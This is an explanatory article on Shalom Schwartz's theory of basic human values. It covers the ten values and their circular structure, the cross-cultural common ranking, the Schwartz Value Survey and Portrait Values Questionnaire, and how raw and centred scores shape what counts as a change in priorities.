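# Value Priorities and the Identity of a Value System in Schwartz's Theory of Basic Human Values

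## Values, value systems and priorities in Schwartz's theory

In social psychology, the theory of basic human values describes what people consider important in life and how those concerns relate to each other. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published its main statement in 1992. He holds that people in all cultures recognise the same ten broad goals, including security, benevolence and self-direction, but differ in how much weight they give each.

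This way of describing people makes it unclear what a change of values would be. Suppose a woman has put freedom above safety for years, but reverses the order after a run of burglaries in her street. She still cares about both. Her values have changed if "her values" means the order in which she ranks these goals, but not if it means the goals themselves.

Milton Rokeach, the American psychologist on whose work Schwartz built, distinguished values from value systems in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). He defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. He defined a value system as an enduring organisation of such beliefs "along a continuum of relative importance", a wording that the entry on values in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* reproduces. By these definitions the woman has kept her values, since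 she still thinks freedom better than constraint and safety better than danger, but her value system has changed because the order of importance of the two beliefs has reversed. A brief reversal would not count as such a change, because Rokeach defined a value system as enduring.

Rokeach listed 36 values, half of them end states such as self-respect and half ways of behaving such as politeness, and asked people to rank each half from most to least important. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, describes the theory as holding that everyone has all 36 values but orders them differently, and that this order is a crucial part of who a person is. Rokeach was more cautious about the list itself, writing that nobody could yet claim it was comprehensive or universal.

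Schwartz kept the idea of an ordered system of values but changed the definition of a value. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. The word "goals" replaces Rokeach's distinction between end states and ways of behaving. Schwartz dropped that distinction partly because of a study by Weishut, in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 89 values, including 16 that appeared both as a noun and as an adjective. The two phrasings received virtually the same ratings. Schwartz also allows ties, as Steinert notes, whereas Rokeach assumed that every value ranks above or below every other.

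### What all values have in common

The fullest list of the features that Schwartz ascribes to values comes from Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter he wrote for the European Social Survey:

1. Values are beliefs with strong ties to feeling. People who prize independence become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.
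2. Values refer to desirable goals, such as social equality or fairness.
3. Values reach beyond particular actions and situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, while a norm or an attitude usually concerns something specific.
4. Values serve as standards by which people judge actions, policies, other people and events.
5. People order their values by importance relative to one another.
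6. The relative importance of the values that bear on an action guides that action.

These features separate values from their neighbours in psychology. Security and independence qualify; thirst and a preference for blue ties do not.

The fifth feature bears most directly on the woman who now puts safety first. Schwartz calls the ordered set a system of value priorities and writes that such systems can characterise both individuals and cultures. He adds in *Basic Human Values* that this ordering helps distinguish values from norms and attitudes. A value's importance is therefore relative by definition. Nearly everyone cares about security, so knowing that she does is much less informative than knowing how much she cares about it compared with the other things she cares about.

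Priorities in this sense include how much more important one value is than another, as well as their order. Two people may both rank freedom above safety, one slightly and the other by a wide margin. This margin matters because most actions serve some values and go against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but go against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. According to the sixth feature, the trade-off among all these values guides the choice, and each value counts according to its relevance to the action and its importance to the person. When one value is only slightly more important than another, other considerations can easily outweigh the difference.

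Schwartz's definition also distinguishes values by the goals they express. A value's importance can vary, so security remains the same value whether a person ranks it first or ninth. The definition does not specify what to call a change in the whole arrangement of a person's values and their priorities, which is usually called a "value system", Rokeach's term.

### The ten basic values

Schwartz groups the many specific things a person might value into ten basic values, according to their goals. He then places these in four groups that form two opposed pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. The table also gives the source he derives each value from.

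| Broader group | Basic value | Central goal | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Biological needs, social coordination |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological needs |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological needs |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success that others recognise by social standards | Social coordination, group survival |
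| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Social coordination, group survival |
| Conservation | Security | A safe and stable society, relationships and self | All three |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Social coordination, group survival |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group survival |
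| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Biological needs, group survival |

Freedom is one of the specific values that represent self-direction, and safety belongs to security, so the woman has moved between two opposing values. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones across from each other. He regards the borders between neighbours as convenient divisions of a continuum, much as people divide up the colours. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values. For instance, it splits security into personal and societal kinds, and makes humility and "face" (the protection of one's public image) separate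 values. Researchers who prefer the original ten can recover them by merging neighbouring values.

### Where the ten come from

Schwartz traces the ten values to three requirements that every individual and society must meet: the biological needs of the organism, the coordination of people who deal with one another, and the survival and welfare of groups. People have to cooperate to meet these requirements, so they put them into words as goals. Conformity, for example, is the goal of restraining impulses that might hurt others, without which interaction would not go smoothly and groups would not hold together. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and from the autonomy and independence that interaction requires. Schwartz suggests that universalism emerges when people meet outsiders, recognise that their groups depend on each other and become aware that natural resources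 are scarce.

Since the requirements are universal, Schwartz (2021) concludes in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people across cultures are likely to recognise the resulting values. This argument makes each of the ten values plausible but does not exclude an eleventh. Schwartz considered adding spirituality, whose goal would be finding meaning in life. It met his formal definition of a value, but he thought it arguable whether it followed from the three requirements and left the question to the survey data.

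### Testing whether the list is complete

Schwartz describes four surveys he designed. The Schwartz Value Survey presents abstract terms, each with a short gloss, and asks how important each is as a guiding principle in the respondent's life. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people by what matters to them, for example someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and asks how much like the respondent each person is. It has a 40-item version and a 21-item version. The European Social Survey uses the 21-item version under the name Human Values Scale. The revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, is the only one of the four that measures all nineteen narrower values.

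Researchers use correlations to find out which items express the same value. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. If people who rate "an exciting life" high mostly rate "a varied life" high too, and those who rate one low rate the other low, the correlation between the two items is near 1. It is negative if high ratings of one go with low ratings of the other, and near 0 if there is no pattern. Schwartz infers an item's meaning from its correlations with all the others. For each sample of respondents, a computer program draws a map that places items close together when their ratings rise and fall together, and the researchers check whether the items for each basic value fall into a region of their own.

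This gave Schwartz a way to look for missing values. He encouraged the local researchers who ran the survey to add items that mattered in their culture and that they thought his list lacked. By the time of the 1994 article, researchers in ten countries had done so, covering 19 samples. Nearly every added item fell in the region of an existing value. Chastity, for example, fell within tradition, and "clever" within achievement. The one partial exception came from Poland, where four items about good citizenship formed a separate region between security and conformity among teachers but fell within security among students. By the time of his later overview, the check covered 18 countries, and Schwartz reports that it found no additional basic value.

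Schwartz also tested for missing values in a way that did not depend on his collaborators' additions. If the survey had missed an important kind of goal, the maps should have shown a large blank area, and he found none. He had reason to think he would have seen one, because a blank regularly appeared when he removed all the items for one of the four broader groups. On the same maps, the spirituality items formed a region in only 42% of the 97 samples, even after he relaxed the rule to require just three of the five items, so he left spirituality off the list.

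Schwartz says that no test can prove the list complete, and he restricts the findings to contemporary literate cultures. Of those 97 samples, 83 consisted of schoolteachers or university students. The blank-area test also works only for goals that would sit on the same circle, so it might miss a value unrelated to all the others. Still, the added items let researchers in many countries test directly whether the list was missing a value, and only the Polish teachers' answers came close to showing that it was.

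### Comparing two sets of priorities

A correlation can also compare the profiles of two people, or of one person at two times, where a profile is a respondent's full set of value scores. A rank correlation replaces each score with its place in the order (first, second, third and so on) before correlating, so it keeps the ranking but discards the distances between scores.

An invented example with five values shows how much the two can differ. The "Before" column is the woman's profile when she still put freedom first, and the other two columns are alternative later profiles.

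| Value | Before | After a narrow swap | After a collapse in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Security | 5.8 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Tradition | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Power | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the narrow swap, self-direction and security trade first and third place, but no score changes by more than 0.2 points. The ordinary correlation with the earlier profile is 0.998, and the rank correlation is 0.6. In the collapse, benevolence and security each lose about half their rating, but the order of the values stays the same. The rank correlation is therefore 1, while the ordinary correlation falls to 0.69. A single swap has a large effect on the rank correlation when there are only five values. With all ten, exchanging first and third place would lower it only to 0.95.

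A psychologist who looked only at the order would say that the woman had changed in the first case and stayed the same in the second. One who also looked at the distances would be inclined to say the reverse. Raising every score by the same amount changes neither statistic, which fits Schwartz's view that importance is relative.

Psychologists also use correlations of this kind to measure how closely whole populations resemble each other. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report that the priorities of 83% of their samples correlate at 0.80 or higher with the common ranking, the average order of the ten values that recurs across most nations.

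## What people share: the circle of conflicts and the common ranking

Schwartz reports both a circle of values and a common ranking of them in almost every population he has studied. The circle describes which values conflict, and the ranking describes which matter most. The two patterns come from different calculations on the same ratings, and either could exist without the other.

### How researchers draw the circle

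Schwartz's original survey lists 56 specific values, such as "pleasure" and "social order". Respondents rate each from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating the rest of a list, they choose and rate the values that matter most and least to them, which anchors both ends of the scale.

The researchers then correlate the ratings of every pair of values across all respondents, which for 56 values means 1,540 correlations. The program that draws Schwartz's maps uses multidimensional scaling to adjust the positions of the 56 points so that, as far as possible, the more highly two values correlate, the closer together they lie. No arrangement fits every pair exactly, and statisticians call the remaining mismatch "stress".

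The program has no information about the ten basic values. At least two judges look for regions on the finished map. Schwartz accepts a region as achievement, for example, if he had judged in advance that at least 70% of the items in it could express that goal. The judges then divide the map into wedges that meet at a common centre. Drawing the boundaries takes some judgement, but this does not affect the positions of the points.

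When Schwartz averaged the results of his first 36 samples, from 20 countries, each of the ten values had its own region. Tradition lay behind conformity, further from the centre, which contradicted an earlier version of the theory, so he revised it. He had predicted the overall pattern of oppositions, but he took tradition's place on the circle from the data.

### The order of the ten values and the two axes

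Schwartz explains the order of the values around the circle by what neighbouring values have in common. The table follows that order once around. Conformity and tradition share a wedge, so each has security on one side and benevolence on the other.

| Neighbouring values | What they share |
|---|---|
| Self-direction and stimulation | Interest in novelty and mastery for their own sake |
| Stimulation and hedonism | Desire for pleasant excitement |
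| Hedonism and achievement | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Achievement and power | Social superiority and esteem |
| Power and security | Control of relationships and resources as a defence against uncertainty |
| Security and conformity | Protection of order and harmony in relationships |
| Security and tradition | Preservation of arrangements that make life predictable |
| Conformity and tradition | Submission to expectations that come from outside |
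| Conformity and benevolence | Approved behaviour that helps close relationships |
| Tradition and benevolence | Devotion to one's own group |
| Benevolence and universalism | Concern for others over selfish interests |
| Universalism and self-direction | Trust in one's own judgement and ease with diversity |

Conformity and tradition are the hardest pair to tell apart. For Schwartz, conformity means deferring to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to religious and cultural customs set in the past.

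Two axes cross the circle. The first has openness to change at one end and conservation at the other. People who accept inherited customs are less likely to seek novelty, and seeking novelty tends to weaken those customs. Freedom and safety conflict in the same way. The woman who put safety first after the burglaries may stay in at night and avoid unfamiliar places, which makes her safer but restricts her life.

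The second axis runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Schwartz argues that pursuing one's own success is likely to get in the way of helping others who need it. Power and universalism conflict similarly, because it is hard to seek dominance over people while treating them as equals.

These are claims about what happens when one person tries to act on both values. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts, and that clashes between particular values, such as tradition and hedonism, are nearly universal. The maps are indirect evidence for this because they show how ratings vary together, not what anyone felt when choosing.

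Even in people's ratings, opposite values do not always appear to conflict. In five samples, the psychologists Ingwer Borg and Anat Bardi found that between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive (*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, 2016). All the correlations were positive among 327 British psychology students, so those who rated power higher than their classmates did also tended to rate universalism, an opposing value, higher. This happens partly because some people give high ratings to nearly everything. Opposite values therefore have the lowest correlations, but these need not be negative. The opposition becomes clearer after researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their ratings, a step called centring.

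### How well the circle fits real samples

Schwartz tested the circle on 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries. The axis from openness to conservation appeared in 96 samples and the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence in 94.

The exact order of the ten values was less regular. Schwartz measured the fit by counting the swaps of neighbouring values needed to turn the observed order into the predicted one. If hedonism lay between stimulation and self-direction, for example, one swap would correct the order. Ten samples needed no swaps, the median was 1.7, and all but one sample came closer to the predicted order than chance would explain. In 29% of samples all ten values had separate regions. In the rest, two or more values, usually neighbours, shared a region, as one would expect if the borders are only convenient divisions of a continuum.

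The fit was better in European and other Western countries than in East Asia and South America. Schwartz concludes that the precise order reasonably approximates the great majority of samples but is not universal. The two axes have much stronger support than the exact position of any one value.

### What the circle predicts about attitudes

Schwartz uses the circle to predict how the ten values relate to any other variable, such as voting, age or an opinion. If a variable correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the rest should fall steadily from the first to the second in both directions around the circle.

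Suppose that voting for a left-wing party has its highest correlation with universalism and its lowest with security. The correlations should then decline in one direction around the circle through benevolence, then conformity and tradition, to security, and in the other through self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. A researcher who knows only the two extremes can therefore predict the order of the values between them and test that prediction against data.

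Schwartz illustrates the method with the European Social Survey of 2002–3. More than 35,000 respondents filled in the values questionnaire and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. He expected the strongest opposition among people who prize conformity and tradition, because most societies have been built around heterosexual family life and departing from it may seem threatening to them. Agreement correlated negatively with those two values and positively with hedonism and universalism. He explains the positive correlations by the importance of personal pleasure to hedonism and of tolerance to universalism.

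Self-direction and stimulation lie between hedonism and universalism on the circle, so if the correlations fall steadily towards conformity and tradition, they must also correlate positively with support for gay people's freedom. This follows from the circle, without a separate theory of why adventurous people would be more tolerant. Tolerance for its own sake could explain the positive correlation with universalism, and the pursuit of pleasure could explain the one with hedonism, but neither alone would predict the pattern across all ten values.

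Schwartz treats an exception to the pattern as a reason to look for special conditions. He cites a study in which the particular relations among Jews, Muslims and Christians in Israel changed how people's values related to their readiness for contact with other groups.

### Whether the circle exists within one person

A correlation across people may show that respondents who rate stimulation higher than average tend to rate tradition lower than average. Schwartz's explanation, however, is that a single person cannot easily pursue both. A pattern across a population does not guarantee that each member's own ratings follow it.

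To test the claim about individuals, psychologists use a method called unfolding, which puts people and values on the same map. Each person's point should lie close to the values they rate as important and far from the others. The researchers first convert each rating to a distance. On a six-point scale, they subtract the rating from 6, so the top rating becomes a distance of 0 and the bottom rating a distance of 5. A program then looks for positions of all the points that minimise the sum of the squared differences between these distances and those on the map.

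If the values form a circle and the woman's point now lies close to security, then conformity and power, on either side of security, would be fairly near her, while self-direction and stimulation would be far away. Her ten ratings should follow the same pattern. The method does not force the values into a circle, so the map would show this pattern only if people's individual ratings did.

Borg and Bardi report that in earlier unfolding analyses of centred ratings, the values formed a circle in all five samples, with the people scattered inside it. The samples ranged from 69 university students in Britain to 2,261 people representative of the British population, and one consisted of students in Iran. Participants answered one of three versions of Schwartz's questionnaires. When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw ratings, the map needed a third dimension, but the values still formed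 a circle on a plane within it. A person's distance from that plane corresponded to their average rating.

These results support Schwartz's explanation better than the correlations alone do. According to Borg and Bardi, a map of this kind mathematically implies the circle across people, but the reverse is not true. Because the ratings come from a single occasion, unfolding cannot establish that a person who begins to care more about security will care less about self-direction.

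In *Age and Personal Values*, Borg, Hertel and Hermann used two representative surveys to compare people of different ages. They found that the age groups had different priorities but largely the same circle, both across and within individuals.

### The common ranking

The circle describes which values go together. To find out which ones people consider most important, Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings instead of correlating them. They used three sets of samples:

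- 13 national samples that were representative or nearly so, ranging from 170 adults in Jerusalem to 3,120 in Finland.
- Schoolteachers from 56 nations, about 14,000 people.
- University students from 54 nations, about 19,000 people.

The sets overlap and together cover 63 nations. Schwartz and Bardi included teachers because they pass values on to children, and students because psychologists study them most. The 13 national samples cover a wider range of ages, occupations and levels of education.

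In those 13 samples, benevolence ranked first, with an average of 4.72 after an adjustment for national differences in how people use the scale. Self-direction and universalism tied for second at 4.42, followed by security (4.38), conformity (4.19), achievement (3.85), hedonism (3.73), stimulation (3.08), tradition (2.85) and power (2.35). The differences between self-direction, universalism and security were not statistically significant, so their order is uncertain.

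The teachers ranked the values in almost the same order as the national samples, and their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the national samples. The students' ratings correlated at 0.97, although they ranked achievement fourth instead of sixth. Giving each region of the world equal weight did not change either group's order.

These averages could still hide large differences between nations, so Schwartz and Bardi also compared each nation with the average of the others in its set, which avoided comparing a nation partly with itself. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

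The finding that 83% of samples correlate at 0.80 or higher is based on Pearson correlations. Schwartz and Bardi's table lists 123 national figures, of which 102 reach 0.80: all 13 national samples, 46 of the 56 teacher samples and 43 of the 54 student samples. They also calculated rank correlations, with a median of 0.91 for the national samples and 0.88 for the teachers, but only 0.82 for the students. A percentage based on rank correlations would therefore probably be lower than 83.

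The most consistent exceptions were the black African samples. On average, their respondents rated conformity above every other value and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation with the common ranking, at 0.57. The African nations' rankings were very similar to one another, with average correlations of 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students, so noise alone doesn't explain their departure from the common ranking. The most representative set includes no black African samples, and its only African sample consists of employed white South Africans.

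### Why so many societies might agree

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies encourage the values that help them function. They propose three requirements, in order of importance: members of families and other close groups must cooperate; people must be willing to work and solve problems; and people must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will become frustrated and withdraw their effort.

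Benevolence comes first on this account because it makes people want to help those close to them even when nobody is watching. Universalism extends concern to outsiders, which matters at school and work but less within the family. Security and conformity help prevent conflict, although they restrict people and discourage new ideas. Self-direction ranks high because it makes people inventive and satisfies them without usually harming anyone else. Achievement motivates people to get work done but may set them against each other. Hedonism and stimulation mainly benefit the individual. Tradition has little effect on everyday dealings with others, and power often involves exploiting other people.

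The authors explain the African results by the respondents' home life. Most of the African respondents lived in large, hierarchical families with little privacy, and households averaged more than ten people. The authors argue that in such homes, clear rules and obedience keep the peace better than personal affection does, and independent behaviour causes trouble.

Schwartz and Bardi call their explanation tentative. They devised it after seeing the ranking, and an explanation that applies three requirements to ten values could probably have fit several other rankings. The household argument makes the theory more testable because it implies that people from large families should resemble each other wherever they live. But they compare whole countries, which differ in much besides family size. They also mention a rival explanation from self-determination theory, which holds that people have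 innate needs for close relationships and autonomy. These needs would explain the high ranks of benevolence and self-direction without reference to what societies need.

Another possibility is that respondents say what they think they are supposed to say, since few people want to tell a researcher that they care more about wealth than honesty. Schwartz and Bardi respond with data from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to their tendency to rate values as important. They also list studies from many countries in which value ratings matched behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation. These findings make pure lip service unlikely, but they mostly concern differences between people. If everyone exaggerated the importance of benevolence to the same degree, its average rating would rise and those differences would stay the same.

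The order may also depend on the items used to measure each value. Security includes "family security", for instance, and might have ranked lower without it. To test this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items into two halves, twenty times, and compared the average ratings from each half. The average correlation was 0.82 after a correction for the shorter questionnaires, and some values moved up or down by two places. They regard this as close agreement, but it supports the position of benevolence at the top and power at the bottom much better than the exact place of security or achievement.

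### Neighbours on the circle can be far apart in the ranking

The average ratings in the second column of the next table do not rise and fall smoothly around the circle, so importance does not follow the circle's order. The last two columns, based on Schwartz and Bardi's comparisons, show how far 149 teachers in Singapore differ from the average for teachers everywhere, and how far students at five American universities differ from the average for students everywhere.

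| Value, in order round the circle | Average in 13 national samples | Singapore teachers' departure | American students' departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 4.42 | −0.48 | −0.21 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | −0.50 | +0.70 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | −0.25 | +0.52 |
| Power | 2.35 | +0.09 | +0.28 |
| Security | 4.38 | +0.46 | −0.13 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | +0.39 | +0.20 |
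| Tradition | 2.85 | +0.56 | +0.14 |
| Benevolence | 4.72 | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | −0.16 | −0.48 |

Tradition lies beside benevolence on the circle, yet its average is almost two points lower. Stimulation is more than a point below its neighbour self-direction. Self-direction and security belong to opposite ends of an axis, but their averages differ by only 0.04.

The map is based on correlations between people's ratings of different values, and these depend only on how far each rating is from the average for that value. If every respondent rated tradition two points higher, its average would also rise by two points and these differences would stay the same. Tradition would move from ninth place to first in the common ranking, but its position on the map would not change.

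The circle therefore describes how people depart from the average, and the Singapore teachers' figures come close to this pattern. They are above average on four consecutive values, from power to tradition, and at or below average on the other six. The American students fit the pattern less well. Their highest figures are for the neighbouring values of hedonism and achievement, but they also rate conformity and tradition slightly above average, which Schwartz and Bardi attribute to the influence of religion in American life. We should expect some irregularity, because the circle comes from differences between individuals, while these figures compare whole groups. Schwartz uses a separate set of dimensions to compare cultures.

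This makes a strong correlation with the common ranking less informative than it seems. The Singapore teachers and the American students both correlate with it at 0.89, but the average ratings that Schwartz and Bardi give for the two groups correlate with each other at only 0.47. On their own, the Singapore ratings suggest that the teachers care about safety and about those close to them, as nearly everyone does. These teachers are distinctive because they give more weight to security, conformity and tradition than other teachers do. Schwartz and Bardi conclude that researchers should always compare a group with the common ranking before describing its values, and should look at ratings as well as ranks, because ranks are less sensitive to differences between groups.

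### Differences between countries and within them

National averages can agree even when individuals do not. If half of a country prized security and the other half freedom, the two values could have the same average even though hardly anyone rated them equally. Schwartz and Bardi compared averages of at least 100 people, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much priorities vary across countries and how far people within a country share them. They used data from about 169,000 respondents in three sources: Schwartz's original survey, with students and teachers in 67 countries; the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples from 19 European countries; and the World Values Survey, a separate international study, with representative samples from 62 countries.

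Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and they take this to refute strong claims that culture determines a person's values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two ways the method could have produced this result. People could have used rating scales differently from country to country, or they could have judged themselves against those around them, so that a fairly conformist person in a very conformist country might report being only average.

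If a value reflects a shared national culture, people in the same country should largely agree about its importance, while countries should differ. Fischer and Schwartz found signs of this pattern only for conformity, which is also the value that the African samples in the earlier study put first. A person's country is a poor guide to how they prioritize the other nine values.

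## How a survey turns ratings into priorities

Most of the people whose responses produced the circle and the common ranking answered questions about one specific goal at a time and never ranked the ten values themselves. Researchers calculated their priorities from these answers, and the calculation affects what can show up as a change in priorities.

### The questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey combines rating with a little ranking, because respondents first pick out the most and least important values on a list and then rate the values on a scale from −1 to 7. Schwartz put more points on the positive side of the scale because respondents in pretests used that side more often. The survey is awkward to run online because respondents must read the list first, and people with little schooling find its abstract terms difficult.

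The Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier to answer. One of its portraits for self-direction begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and adds that she likes to do things in her own original way. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). Schwartz simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. He asks respondents how much the portrait resembles them, not how much they resemble the portrait, because people who start from themselves may think of many traits that the portrait leaves out and overlook the value they share with it.

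The 40-item and 21-item versions use two-sentence portraits. The 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, uses one-sentence portraits, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity, so respondents don't have to give a single answer to two different statements. The table gives Schwartz's comparison of the four questionnaires.

| | Schwartz Value Survey | PVQ, 40 items | PVQ, 21 items | PVQ-RR |
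|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 40 | 21 | 57 |
| Minutes needed by most respondents | 10–20 | 4–8 | 2–5 | 4–8 |
| Average internal consistency of the ten values | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Samples whose maps separate all ten values | 30% | 44% | 79% | 80% |

Internal consistency measures how closely the items for one value agree, with a maximum of 1. The figures are low partly because each value has few items and because Schwartz picked items that cover different sides of a value, such as wealth and authority for power. The 21-item version separates the values surprisingly well for its length, but its samples all had more than 1,000 respondents and came from relatively developed countries, and both make separation easier.

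None of the items mentions a particular policy or situation. To explain why, Schwartz points to a rival questionnaire by political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by which goals they chose for their country. One of the materialist goals was fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced it with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more of them when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Answers to such items could therefore change with the economy even if people's values had not.

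The two types of questionnaire give similar results for groups but less similar results for individuals. Israeli students answered both the Schwartz Value Survey and a portrait questionnaire, and the average importance of the ten values in one correlated at 0.95 with the averages in the other. For single values, the correlations across students ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. A student who scored high on conformity in one questionnaire could easily have a middling score in the other, even though the group's ranking of the values was nearly the same in both.

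Even one questionnaire gives somewhat different results on different days. When students in Israel answered the portraits twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security. In Germany, where the gap was six weeks, they ranged from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement. Few of the students' priorities could have changed much in so short a time, so a good part of the difference is probably measurement error.

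### Raw and centred scores

A respondent's raw score for a value is the average of her ratings on the items for that value. Someone who answers 5 and 4 to the two benevolence portraits in the 21-item version has a raw score of 4.5. Researchers first have to check the direction of the response scale. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the scale, lists "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so researchers who want a high score to mean high importance must reverse the ratings.

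Raw scores are hard to compare because people use the scale differently. According to Schwartz, some rate most values as highly important, some keep to the middle, and others give high ratings to only a few. A benevolence score of 4.5 is low for someone whose average answer is 5.2 but high for someone whose average is 3.5. Centring subtracts each person's average from their scores, which gives the first person −0.7 for benevolence and the second +1.0.

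The correction also follows from Schwartz's view that trade-offs between values guide behaviour. He gives the example of adopting innovations such as the internet, which appeals to people who value stimulation and puts off people who value tradition. By this reasoning, someone who rates both values at 6 is in much the same position as someone who rates both at 3.

When Schwartz proposed the 21-item scale, researchers more often used a different correction. They kept the raw scores and added each person's average rating to the analysis as a separate variable, or covariate, which in effect compares people who have the same average. Both corrections leave the spread of a person's ratings unchanged. Some researchers also divide by this spread, which makes a person who gives every value a 4 or a 5 appear to distinguish between values as sharply as one who uses the whole scale. Schwartz objects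 that this magnifies errors in the answers. He also assumes that some people really do distinguish more sharply between their values than others.

The manual for the revised questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), distinguishes analyses that call for centred scores from those that do not. Borg and Bardi point out that Schwartz recommends raw ratings for drawing maps of the circle.

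### When the rating stays the same and the score rises

Suppose the woman who came to put safety above freedom had filled in a portrait questionnaire before and after the burglaries. The table gives invented scores for all ten values. To keep the arithmetic simple, every value has the same number of items, so her average rating is the average of the ten raw scores, which is 4.30 before and 3.85 after.

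| Value | Raw score before | Raw score after | Centred score before | Centred score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 5.0 | +1.20 | +1.15 |
| Universalism | 5.3 | 4.8 | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| Self-direction | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.70 | +0.65 |
| Security | 4.8 | 4.8 | +0.50 | +0.95 |
| Conformity | 4.4 | 3.9 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Achievement | 4.2 | 3.7 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Hedonism | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
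| Stimulation | 3.6 | 3.1 | −0.70 | −0.75 |
| Tradition | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| Power | 2.8 | 2.3 | −1.50 | −1.55 |

Her rating of security stayed the same, but its centred score rose from +0.50 to +0.95. Her other nine ratings each fell by half a point, but their centred scores fell by only 0.05. Someone who saw only the last two columns would probably conclude that security had become much more important to her and that the other nine values mattered about as much as before.

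That may be true. She may care half a point more about security and also have started using the scale more sparingly, which lowers every rating by half a point. The two effects would cancel for security and leave the other nine values half a point lower. Or she may use the scale exactly as she used to, care as much about security as ever, and care less about the other nine. She may also have changed a little in each of these ways. We cannot tell from her raw ratings either, because each rating depends on both how much she cares and how she uses the scale.

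Her priorities have changed under all of these explanations. Security has gained half a point relative to every other value, moving past self-direction and from fourth place to a tie for second with universalism. Her centred score for security rose by 0.45, but how much she cares about being safe may not have risen by that amount.

If her rating of security had also fallen by half a point, all ten centred scores would have stayed the same, whether she had come to care somewhat less about everything or had merely become a stricter rater.

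### Why centred scores sum to zero

The ten centred scores in each column of the table add up to zero, because the differences between a set of numbers and their average always do. When security's centred score rose by 0.45, the other nine had to fall by a total of 0.45, or 0.05 each. In the real 21-item questionnaire, universalism has three items and the other values have two, so the scores add up to zero only if universalism counts one and a half times as much as each of the others.

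This constraint affects the correlations between values. Suppose that *k* centred scores all vary equally across respondents, with variance *s*², and that the average correlation between them is *r*. The variance of their sum is then

*ks*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*².

Since the sum is zero for every respondent, its variance is also zero, so *r* = −1/(*k* − 1). With ten values, the average correlation is −1/9, or about −0.11. With only two, it would be −1, and the values would appear to be perfect opposites even if people's feelings about them were unrelated. Real scores do not all vary equally, but every value must still correlate negatively with at least one other.

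In Borg and Bardi's samples the average correlation between raw scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.39, so centring makes a considerable difference. Centring itself produces some of the negative correlations between opposite values.

The circle appears on maps drawn from correlations with or without centring, as it does in unfolding. Borg and Bardi drew correlation maps from both raw and centred scores in six samples. Centred scores fitted better in all six when the ten values were forced onto a perfect circle, but raw scores fitted slightly better when the points could move freely.

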